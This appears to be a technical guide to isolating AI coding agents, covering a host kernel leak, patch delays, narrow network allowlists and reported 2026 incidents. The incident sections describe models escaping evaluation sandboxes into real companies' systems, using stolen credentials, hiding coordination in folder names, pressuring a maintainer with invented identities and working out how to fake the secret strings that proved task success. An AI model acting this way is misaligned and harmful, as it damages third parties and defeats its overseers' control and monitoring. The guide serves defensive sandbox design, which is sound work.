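According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that Yibelo had demonstrated the memory leak on its production sandboxes. Each packet could return about 32 bytes, and the leak could continue for as long as the guest kept sending packets. A million packets could return about 32 megabytes if each carried different data. Yibelo crashed a host and ran code on it as root only in his own lab, on machines he had set up to match Vercel's. He says he does not claim to have run commands as root in any vendor's production systems.

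Vercel said that none of the reports it received showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. There were no known attacks when the flaw became public. But host kernel memory can contain pieces of other guests' traffic and files the host has recently read, so a leak can do harm even if it doesn't let an attacker run code. A leak may also be harder to notice than code execution, because it doesn't have to crash anything.

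CVE-2026-99999 is the flaw's real identifier, though it looks like a placeholder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces the record, which dates from 15 October and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The record classifies the attack as local, meaning that the attacker must already be running code in a guest. That requirement is a real obstacle if a company's guests run only its own software, but an agent sandbox meets it from the start.

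The flaw is not in KVM, according to AlmaLinux, although early reports said it was. On 3 October Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced a "KVM 0day", and Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeated the label two days later. An operator who responded to the announcement by turning off nested virtualization, the right stopgap for Januscape, would have gained no protection against PwnEscape. Yibelo also found no misconfiguration at Vercel, so a lax configuration was not the cause.

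The kernel fix checks the checksum position before the kernel uses it. Its author describes this check as an additional safeguard, because the kernel should reject packets with an invalid position when they arrive, but the code for that was not ready. Operators should therefore expect a second update.

### Data left on a disk

One customer's data can reach another without a sandbox escape. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a vulnerability in Containers, its service for running customers' container images, that could expose data earlier workloads had left on a disk. Researchers at the company Accomplish found the vulnerability, and Cloudflare has since fixed it.

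A better hypervisor does not solve this problem, because the host deliberately gave the new guest the disk it is reading. In an agent sandbox, the leftover data could include a private repository or a key that an earlier job wrote to a file. Operators who reuse storage can encrypt each guest's disk with its own key and destroy the key when the job ends, or make sure that a new guest reads zeros from any block it has not yet written. To test either method, they can have one job write a recognisable marker, delete that guest, and have a later job search its raw disk for the marker. Memory and shared caches are worth checking in the same way.

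### How long a known flaw stays open

After a kernel flaw is disclosed, a host can stay vulnerable for as long as the distribution takes to deliver the corrected kernel plus the interval between restarts. If the package takes 21 days and the operator installs updates and restarts the hosts once a week, the host can be vulnerable for up to 28 days, because the package may arrive just after a restart.

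| Package arrives after | Hosts restart | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Weekly | 28 days |
| 21 days | Daily | 22 days |
| 3 days | Weekly | 10 days |
| 3 days | Daily | 4 days |

Restarting more often helps little if the distribution is slow to release fixes. Using a faster source of packages cuts the exposure much more. The three-day delay is realistic, since Januscape became public on 6 July 2026 and AlmaLinux's security notice for version 9, *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026), is dated 9 July. Other distributions took longer. Debian had fixed a newer release on 5 July but still had no fix for Debian 12 the next day. On 11 July, Arnold listed the fix as pending for every Ubuntu release.

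The calculation also understates the operator's exposure, because it starts at disclosure. The fix for Januscape entered the main Linux source on 19 June, 17 days before the announcement. Anyone who understood the change could have started work on an exploit then. The 28 days become 45 if counted from that date. For PwnEscape the gap was about a week. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline update* (2026) lists the new checksum check among 130 notable changes in its summary for 8–9 October. AlmaLinux's corrected kernels were still in testing the day after the CVE appeared.

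Turning such a change into an attack used to take considerable skill and time. In Dinaburg's first round, the agent produced an exploit to try in about an hour, although it did not work properly. The agent later worked in 12-hour stretches, and 56 of those would fit in a 28-day window.

An operator can sometimes block an attack before the patched package arrives. For Januscape, turning off nested virtualization was enough, and it could have prevented Dinaburg's first crash. Arnold cautions that this may disrupt legitimate work. The example agent does not need to start virtual machines, so its operator would lose nothing by turning the feature off.

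### Maintaining the host

The easiest measure is to remove what the job does not use. A command-line coding agent does not need a display, sound, USB or support for old versions of Windows. The same applies to the host. In Dinaburg's test, the agent could reach a print server it did not need. AppArmor stopped the attack on this unpatched server, which is a good reason to leave such restrictions on.

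Keeping up with fixes is harder, because many aren't marked as security fixes. Two of the bugs in Dinaburg's test had never received a CVE or a security label. A flaw that let a user in a container become root on the host also had no CVE when AlmaLinux (2026) released a test kernel for it at the end of June. Labels can also be misleading. Ubuntu's notice introduces Januscape as a local privilege escalation and only further down explains that another customer's guest could compromise the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* rates it Important, the company's second-highest rating.

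It therefore makes sense to track components instead of labels. A sandbox has only a few, namely the kernel, the monitor, its networking library and whatever shares files with the guest. Someone should know which version of each is running and what its developers have changed since. Nobody can study 130 kernel changes a day for hidden security fixes, although a model could do a first pass, much as the agent did for the opposite purpose. It is simpler to take every release of a maintained upstream kernel series, which includes the unlabelled fixes. This means accepting more change. Dinaburg ran Debian 12 because it was stable, but as a result he still had old bugs.

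A machine with an old kernel version number may be safe, because distributions often copy a single fix into an older kernel. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* advises administrators to check the package's changelog as well as the version number. After the package is installed, the old kernel keeps running until the machine restarts, so Lukoshko's instructions end with a restart. Similarly, a guest that is already running when QEMU or libslirp is updated keeps using the copy that was in memory when it started.

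Live patching, which changes the kernel while it runs, can remove the wait for a restart. TuxCare, a company that sells such patches, has published guidance for Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another KVM escape. Someone still has to write and test each patch, and hosts remain exposed until it is ready.

Operators with several hosts can replace them instead of repairing them. They set up a new host from an image with the latest fixes, send new jobs to it, let the old host's jobs finish and then erase the old host. Agent jobs are usually short enough to make this practical. Rebuilding also removes anything an intruder has left on the host, which a restart may not. Because it destroys evidence too, logs should go to another machine while the host is running. A host that freezes without an obvious cause should stay out of service until someone has looked at what its guests were doing, since a frozen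 machine was the first sign of the attack in Dinaburg's test.

None of this fixes a zero-day, and there is no way to calculate how long the exposure to one will last. The remaining defence is to limit what an escaped agent would find. Jobs that handle strangers' code should not share a host with trusted internal jobs, and neither group should share one with the systems that hold keys or build software for release. If two customers must never see each other's data, they need separate physical machines. This costs more because some of those machines will be partly idle.

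The developer with the example agent has only one computer, which also holds their own work. An up-to-date microVM with nested virtualization switched off is reasonable protection for a library upgrade. An agent whose job is to search for security flaws should run on a spare machine with no keys, personal files or access to the rest of the network.

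## Writing network rules that are not too broad

An operator's network rules can allow unwanted traffic even when the host is fully patched. The example agent has to reach its model, a package registry and one GitHub repository. Suppose its tests also use a database on the company's network. A hurried first policy might allow three domains and the company's private address range, and leave DNS lookups unrestricted. The job would run, but the agent could also publish software, write to other people's repositories and search the company's network. It is safer to start with no network access and add one rule at a time, checking what else each rule permits.

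### Starting with the network closed

Some products leave the network open by default. Vercel's sandboxes default to `allow-all`, which lets the guest reach the whole public internet. On Docker's hosted agent platform, an empty allowlist has let the sandbox reach every destination that had no deny rule, according to Docker's *Network policies*, although an operator would expect it to block everything. Docker says a developer creating a sandbox there can choose the Open or Balanced preset or write a custom policy. The example job would need a custom policy.

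If an operator switches Docker's cloud sandboxes to `deny-all`, existing allow rules stay in force until the operator resets the policy. The developer should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the guest before adding any rule. In a series of security tests, nobody made this check in time, and the consequences came to light in the summer of 2026.

### The tests that were supposed to be offline

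In July and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. All three had used environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks before release.

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs examined. Anthropic's prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew until the review.

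Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a fourth incident was not discovered until August because the July search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

| Model | What led it outside | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
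| Early Opus 4.6, one run | It could not abort its task | Systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real domain | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised a real system in all four runs and carried on |
| Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 systems that ran the package, and then a security company's database | Talked itself back into believing in the simulation |
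| Internal research model, one run | It could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | One company's web application | Stopped |

Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences, since nobody designed the incidents as a comparison. When it later re-ran the research model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an operator to leave the network open and trust the model.

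The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. Opening one outside web page from the test environment would have revealed the fault immediately. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, so environments of this kind had been online, at least some of the time, for about six months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

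*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, concentrates on the exercise whose invented company name matched a real domain. The exercise simulated a malicious employee trying to reach the company's production database. Irregular's engineers had searched for real companies with that name but missed the little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed within them. Fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring was difficult because the logs of an attack exercise contain many attacks even when it runs as intended.

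Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The matching name can therefore explain only some of the break-ins, though all of them involved the open connection.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it had found. Meta disclosed an incident of its own the next day. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta blamed its testing partner for giving the model internet access. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. CyberInsider reports that Irregular told Reuters this was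 the environment fault it had already disclosed, not a sandbox escape.

In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring. This is fair, since a customer can also check whether a supplier's sandbox is connected to the internet. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

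Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside testers. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies this setup before every evaluation. The example agent can start with the same setup.

### The model's API

A rule that allows the model provider's whole domain, such as `*.anthropic.com`, is much broader than the agent needs. To call the model, the agent only has to send POST requests to one path on one host, over port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. POST is the request method for sending data, as GET is for fetching it, and the path is the part of the address after the host name.

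Docker's *Policy concepts* describes how to write a narrow network rule for a local sandbox. A rule that names only a host covers every port, method and path on that host. A rule can also list a port, methods and a path pattern, and the proxy then checks each request separately. If an agent only needs to call a model, limiting the path to model calls also blocks access to the provider's file storage.

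A narrow allow rule has no effect if a broader one remains. Docker's allow rules add up, so if a preset already permits the whole host, adding a rule for a single path doesn't block the other paths. The developer has to delete the broad rule or add a deny rule, which always overrides allow rules.

A rule that restricts host, port, method and path does not restrict which account receives the data. In the Cowork attack, the user's files went to Anthropic's API, which the rule allowed, but into the attacker's account. The domain identifies only whose computers will receive the data, and a service with millions of customers can pass it to any of them. The proxy should therefore discard any key that the guest sends and insert the operator's own, so that an attacker's key inside the guest cannot be used for model calls.

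Not every proxy can enforce all this. A proxy can read methods, paths and keys only if it terminates TLS, and Anthropic notes that the proxy built into Claude Code checks only the host name. Docker's cloud sandboxes cannot restrict methods or paths either. Developers using these products can limit which hosts the agent reaches, but beyond that they have to rely on the key's permissions or put a stricter proxy in front.

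### The package registry

Docker's *Policies* offers a ready-made rule for package managers, which permits `*.npmjs.org`, `*.pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` and `github.com`. The rule is too broad for the example job because it opens a JavaScript registry that the agent does not need, and all of GitHub. The pattern `*.pypi.org` is also a poor fit because, under Docker's matching rules, it includes `upload.pypi.org`, where developers publish packages, but not `pypi.org`, where Python's installer looks them up.

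The installer needs to fetch an index from `pypi.org` and files from `files.pythonhosted.org`. This takes one rule for each host, permitting only GET requests to the path that holds the index or the files. The agent can then install any public package but cannot open a PyPI account or upload anything. Mythos 5 needed to open an account and upload to PyPI, and had to register an email address first.

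The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agents needed to read from some websites, but the institute let them write to any website. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

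A read-only rule does not stop all outgoing data, because the address in a GET request can contain information. PyPI records requests in its own logs, which an attacker normally cannot read, but on a domain that rents out space, the customer renting it may see every request sent there. Docker's default pattern `*.googleapis.com` is broad enough to include Google's storage service, where anyone can open an account. Docker's *Security model* advises removing default entries that the job does not need. If the tests need files from cloud storage, the rule should name one storage bucket, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* recommends.

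The developer can also limit how long a rule applies. Vercel suggests installing dependencies during a trusted setup and removing access to the registry before any generated code runs. Modal's *Networking and security* shows how to change the policy while a sandbox is running, starting with every destination open and later narrowing the list to `api.openai.com` and `*.github.com`. Narrowing access over time is a good idea, but both policies are too broad for the example agent. Installing a Python package can run the package's own code, which could reach the whole internet under the first policy. The second policy allows access to `gist.github.com`, where any GitHub user can publish text.

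For the library upgrade, the other rules should be just as strict during installation as afterwards. The developer blocks access to the registry once the new versions are installed. If a test shows that another version is needed, the agent can ask for access again. When removing a rule that allows access, the developer should also end any open connections. With a plain host rule, Docker's proxy checks permission only once per connection, so an existing connection might keep working after the rule is removed.

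### One repository on GitHub

A rule that allows all of `github.com` gives an agent access to everyone else's repositories, issues and comments as well as its own project. Docker says an agent could use these to send data out. At AISI, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but a person refused the code. A coding agent with such a rule could reach the same pages.

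In Docker's local sandboxes, the plain rule covers every port, including the one for SSH, and Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent by default. Together, these could let the AI agent push to any repository the developer's SSH keys give access to. SSH traffic also has no method or path for the proxy to check, which is another reason to switch off the forwarding and have Git use HTTPS.

For GitHub access, a rule that allows only the repository's own path works better than one that restricts the HTTP method. It lets Git fetch and push there but blocks other repositories and the pages for comments and new accounts. Restricting the method helps little because Git uses POST for both fetching and pushing, and GitHub's GraphQL interface accepts both queries and changes as POST requests to one path.

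The key that the proxy adds should also be limited. It should cover only this repository, expire soon after the job, and lack permission to change the files that control GitHub's automation. As with the model's API, the proxy should discard any key that the agent supplies, because keeping the operator's key outside the guest does not stop the agent from using somebody else's. During the AISI test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's model had left in public.

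Even if a network rule specifies a path and the agent's key is limited, the agent can still overwrite the project's main branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code prevents this with a Git proxy. The guest has a credential that works only at this proxy. The proxy checks the credential, confirms that the push goes to the configured branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token. A team without such a proxy can protect the main branch in GitHub's settings.

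Anyone who can read the repository can read what the agent pushes, so the agent can still publish data through a public repository. A push can also start automation that runs outside the sandbox with its own network access.

### Internal addresses

The best place for the test database is inside the guest, where it needs no network rule. If the tests must use a shared server, the rule should allow only one address and one port. Company networks often use the private range `10.0.0.0/8`, which contains about 16.8 million addresses. A rule allowing the whole range would let the agent try to connect to every administration page, file server and colleague's machine it can reach there.

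Programs on a rented machine can use the cloud metadata service, at a fixed internal address, to get configuration details and often temporary keys to the cloud account. A guest that can reach the service may be able to collect those keys, even if the proxy hides all the others. Very few coding jobs need access to the service.

In May 2026, Docker said its default settings blocked private addresses, the host's loopback address and link-local addresses, which usually include the metadata service. Its current description says more generally that the defaults block every TCP destination without a matching rule. In either case, a developer whose agent needs one server in the private range should not deny the whole range, because Docker's deny rules always override allow rules and would block that server too. It is enough to allow the server, leave the other private addresses to the default, and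 explicitly deny the metadata address in case someone later writes a broader allow rule.

### Name lookups and other protocols

A policy that covers only web traffic can leave other routes out of the sandbox open. The OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot through DNS used ordinary name lookups, which many operators do not think of as outbound traffic. The guest rarely needs to make lookups itself, because the proxy can find the address after it has approved the name. Docker sends the guest's lookups through a resolver that applies the network policy. It also disables UDP, the protocol that most lookups use, and blocks ICMP, which carries messages such as pings. Vercel's `deny-all` mode refuses all lookups.

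An outgoing connection can also let outsiders in, a risk that operators could miss if they think only about what an agent may send. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered with tunnelling providers, which relay traffic from the internet to a machine that has no public address. It then used a tunnel to make a server in its test environment reachable from outside. The attempt served no purpose, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had connected. An allowlist without tunnelling providers would have prevented the tunnel.

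Some software fails under a strict policy because it ignores the proxy settings and tries to connect directly. Anthropic gives the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, as an example. The developer can change the program's settings or redirect its traffic to the proxy instead of allowing direct connections, which would defeat the policy. However, redirection may not work with Docker's path rules, because Docker blocks any connection to a path-restricted host that its proxy cannot inspect.

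### Broad rules or staged exceptions

The argument for broad rules is that narrow ones cause problems. A package may need a file from a host that isn't on the list, and an agent that cannot fetch it may give up or improvise. Anthropic warns testers that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after failing to reach their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had convinced the agent that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. Irregular separately argues that, in its own field, a test without internet access can understate what a model could do for attackers, because attackers use the internet.

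These are good reasons to make sure that the agent can finish its job within the policy, but weak reasons to open the network. The agents in these incidents already had broad access and still improvised, and because of that access, outsiders bore the consequences. Irregular's argument for realism applies to some security tests, but not to routine tasks such as upgrading a library.

The developer should also describe the limits truthfully. Irregular's environments did not match the prompt, which gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends phrasing a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

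Missing permissions are easiest to find in a trial run with the developer present. The proxy blocks and logs any request the policy doesn't cover, and the developer decides whether the job needs it. In Claude Code, the user can refuse a blocked request, allow it once or allow it permanently, according to Anthropic. Docker's local sandboxes also prompt the user when no rule matches, but an approved destination stays open until the developer removes the rule. Approving one download may therefore permit later uploads to the same host. If the agent will need the access again, the developer should replace the approval with a rule for the exact method and path.

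Nobody is there to approve requests during an unattended run, so the refusal message should tell the agent that a policy blocked the request and that it should record what access it needs and continue with other work. Otherwise the agent may mistake the refusal for a technical fault and try to get around it. The developer can review the requests the next morning and give each new rule a reason and an end date. The developer can also use the log to decide which rules to remove. If several upgrades have finished without using a permission, the next one probably does not need it.

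| What the job needs | First policy | Final policy | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | `*.anthropic.com` | POST to one path on the API host, port 443, with the operator's key only | Send anything it can read to the model provider |
| Packages | `*.pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` | GET requests for the index and package files, until installation ends | Install a harmful package |
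| The project's code | `github.com` | One repository's path and one branch, with a short-lived key for that repository | Push harmful code or private data to that branch |
| Test database | `10.0.0.0/8` | A database inside the guest, or one address and port | Read or damage the test data |
| Name lookups | Unfiltered | Made by the proxy for approved hosts | Cause lookups of approved names |
| SSH, UDP and ICMP | SSH open to GitHub, the rest unchecked | Blocked | Nothing over these protocols |
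| Anything else | Assumed to be blocked | Blocked, tested before the job, with logged exceptions that expire | Use an exception until it expires |

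## When an allowed service becomes the way out

Network rules control which services the guest may contact, but not what those services contact in turn, so an allowed service can become an indirect way out. Files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own API, for example. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a server meant to supply them with software packages, and got into Hugging Face's production systems.

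### Drawing the network as a graph

An allowlist lists only the systems the guest can contact directly. To find everything the guest can reach, the operator can mark each system as a point and draw an arrow from one system to another wherever the first can cause a request to the second. The guest can reach every point it can get to by following the arrows, in any number of steps.

Suppose a company runs the example agent on its own server and lets the guest contact two services, a package mirror and the company's Git server. A package mirror keeps copies of public packages so the company's machines don't have to download them from the internet.

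| From | Can cause a request to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | Package mirror | The agent installs packages |
| Guest | Git server | The agent pushes its work |
| Package mirror | PyPI | The mirror fetches packages it does not have |
| Package mirror | Storage server | The mirror keeps its copies there |
| Git server | Build machine | Each push starts the tests |
| Build machine | Release server | A successful build goes out to customers |

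The operator starts with the two allowed services and adds the systems they point to: PyPI, the storage server and the build machine. The next round adds the release server, and the round after that adds nothing, so the search is complete. The two allowlist entries give the guest some access to four other systems, none of which appears in any rule.

The drawing also shows which links are most useful to cut. If pushes from the agent's branch no longer start a build, the guest can no longer reach the build machine or the release server. Cutting the mirror's link to PyPI blocks just one system, but PyPI is the only system on the internet that the guest can reach.

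An arrow doesn't mean the guest has full control. If the mirror works as intended, the guest can choose which package the mirror requests from PyPI and little else. If the mirror has a flaw, the guest may be able to make it connect to anything its machine can reach. It therefore helps to make two drawings, one of which shows the requests each service is supposed to make. The other shows every connection the network would let those services open if the agent took over all the ones it can reach. If the mirror's machine can connect to any address, the second drawing includes the whole internet.

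Ordinary network diagrams omit some of the paths a guest can use. If one guest can write a file that another guest reads and acts on, the first can benefit from the second's access. If 1,000 guests share a writable store, one guest with internet access may be enough to give the rest a path to the internet. An agent that finds a key gains a path to whatever the key opens. Some public websites, such as screenshot services, will fetch any page a visitor names, so an allowlist that includes one of them lets the guest read most of the web.

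### The package mirror at OpenAI

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. Its research agents worked in containers and got their packages from Artifactory, a JFrog mirror that OpenAI ran on its own network. The mirror was meant to let agents install software without contacting public registries directly. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Some could also view internet content through a web cache, under central rules.

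The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not reach without internet access. It tried server-side request forgery on the mirror, an attack that makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent could not find a protein database and wrote a note to the mirror asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the mirror as a message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credential allowed them to write to the mirror.

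On 26 May, agents used request forgery to reach the internet through the mirror, partly with information from the message board. The same day, other agents wrote to Hugging Face through the web cache, which forwarded write requests as well as reads. They used six publicly exposed user tokens they had found to create a repository and a small relay application. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

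On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used the shared credential and an authentication flaw that JFrog did not know about to become administrators of the mirror. Within three days they were running their own code on it. An alert went off on 27 June, but no one stopped the evaluation in response. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror, and the engineers who came to restore it discovered the takeover.

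OpenAI then rebuilt the mirror. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. The new mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent used a different flaw, also unknown to JFrog, to open a public bug-tracking site through the mirror.

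### From the mirror to Hugging Face

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. Later on 8 July, agents working on it built a new message board. OpenAI had restricted what the agents could send to the mirror, but they could still create folders, so they put their messages in the folder names.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machines that held their containers. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it even though it had root. It got out by exploiting the mirror, which could send requests that the agent's own machine could not.

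Agents also gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over a container that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a relay. The customer was running a public application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, and the application did not require users to log in. Modal's platform itself was not breached. The agents also sent requests through public screenshot services and similar tools, which worked as designed.

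On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing, and the response contained production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server through a template-injection flaw, in which software treats part of a document as code. In less than 13 hours, they expanded their access from one worker to administrator level across several clusters.

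By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one of the machines running those workers, and downloaded four private code repositories. At each stage, they used stolen credentials to get further access. For example, they used a key to Hugging Face's private network to connect the container at Modal to it and access non-public source code. They also changed one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nothing was released. The mirror also carried traffic inwards, and on 12 July an agent used it to bring a private 731 MB benchmark file into OpenAI's environment.

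Most of the agents had already gone by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many stopped running at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suggest that an outside process killed them, since no agent had mentioned running out of budget, but they don't know what that process was. OpenAI therefore can't be credited with containing the attack at that point.

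### Four causes, and what each contributed

The mirror fetched content on request, and the network allowed it to connect to the internet, so it was a possible exit from the start. Without that internet access, an agent with full control of the mirror would still have been inside OpenAI's network.

The June takeover started with the shared credential, which also made it impossible to tell runs apart in the mirror's login records. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads before the July evaluations, but the agents still got out. Removing it achieved little because the rebuilt mirror answered some requests without a login, and on 9 July it issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not identified themselves.

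Storage that agents could write to and others could read made the attack much larger. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They count about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 20% of the agents active on the board were involved before one confirmed on 11 July that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share rose above 90% afterwards. The agents did not need the new board to get out, however. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt mirror to 16:01 on 8 July, nearly 16 hours after the first successful connection to the internet. Separate storage would probably have kept the incident smaller without preventing the escape.

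The remaining cause was a series of flaws that JFrog did not know about, at least four of which the report describes. Besides the authentication flaw and the one behind the July escape, agents used flaws in how the mirror stored container images and how it processed Ruby packages. The container image flaw is one of the disagreements between proxies and destinations. OpenAI blocked the functions that it knew the agents had abused, but this stopped them for less than two days.

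The agents had a strong reason to keep looking. The benchmark's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. An operator can reduce the pressure by removing impossible tasks and letting agents report that they are stuck, but should not rely on these measures to close a route.

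People disagree about how much of this was new. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it a classic failure of isolation, because agents that were supposed to be separate could all reach one component with network access. He notes that browser makers have long assumed that someone will eventually break their sandboxes. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

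Horatau is right about the exit, because a mirror with no route to the internet would have closed the path the agents took, and engineers knew how to build one long before 2026. The researchers have a point about what comes next, since agents that find several unknown flaws in one product within weeks will also test its replacement. That is a reason to prefer designs that still contain agents after they find a flaw.

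### Where the accounts differ

The public record comes from OpenAI, from Hugging Face and from Wijk and colleagues, each of whom saw a different part of the evidence.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and says that the model behind it was unknown. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI on 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

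Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, by matching agent logs recovered from the container at Modal with records from its own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary. The reconstruction is a good source for what happened on Hugging Face's systems, but the logs contain nothing from May or June, when the agents were learning to use the mirror. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the benchmarks. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of four private repositories, because those held Hugging Face's own code.

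OpenAI changed its description of the escape. On 21 July, it said that the models had exploited the mirror and then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access (OpenAI, 2026). In its August report, the mirror itself sends the requests to the internet. The difference affects the remedy. If the agents had needed another machine, better separation inside the network might have stopped them. If they needed only the mirror, its own internet connection had to be removed. The August report is the better guide because it is more detailed and gives times for each event.

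The accounts also disagree about motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face say the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that proved success. They held back because they believed a second check of their transcripts would disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. No such check existed, so they could have submitted the strings.

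Wijk and colleagues are probably right about this, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. But their evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are easier to check than the model's summaries of the agents' reasoning.

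For someone designing a sandbox, the disagreement means that keeping the answers to a test off the internet would not have removed the agents' reason to go there.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw a model get from limited network access to the open internet before OpenAI did, and described the case in April 2026 in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. During a behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

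Anthropic does not say which service or flaw the model used, so it is unclear which remedy would have worked. But a short list of permitted services was not enough to confine this model. Anthropic adds that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, were on a separate system, and that the model did not show it could reach them or any of the company's internal services.

The user had asked for that escape, so the model's behavior in training is better evidence of its inclination. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts and found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions without being asked, to download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the test. At those rates, a company that trains a model over a million episodes should expect about 500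 attempts and 100 successes, while a developer who runs one agent a day might never see an attempt.

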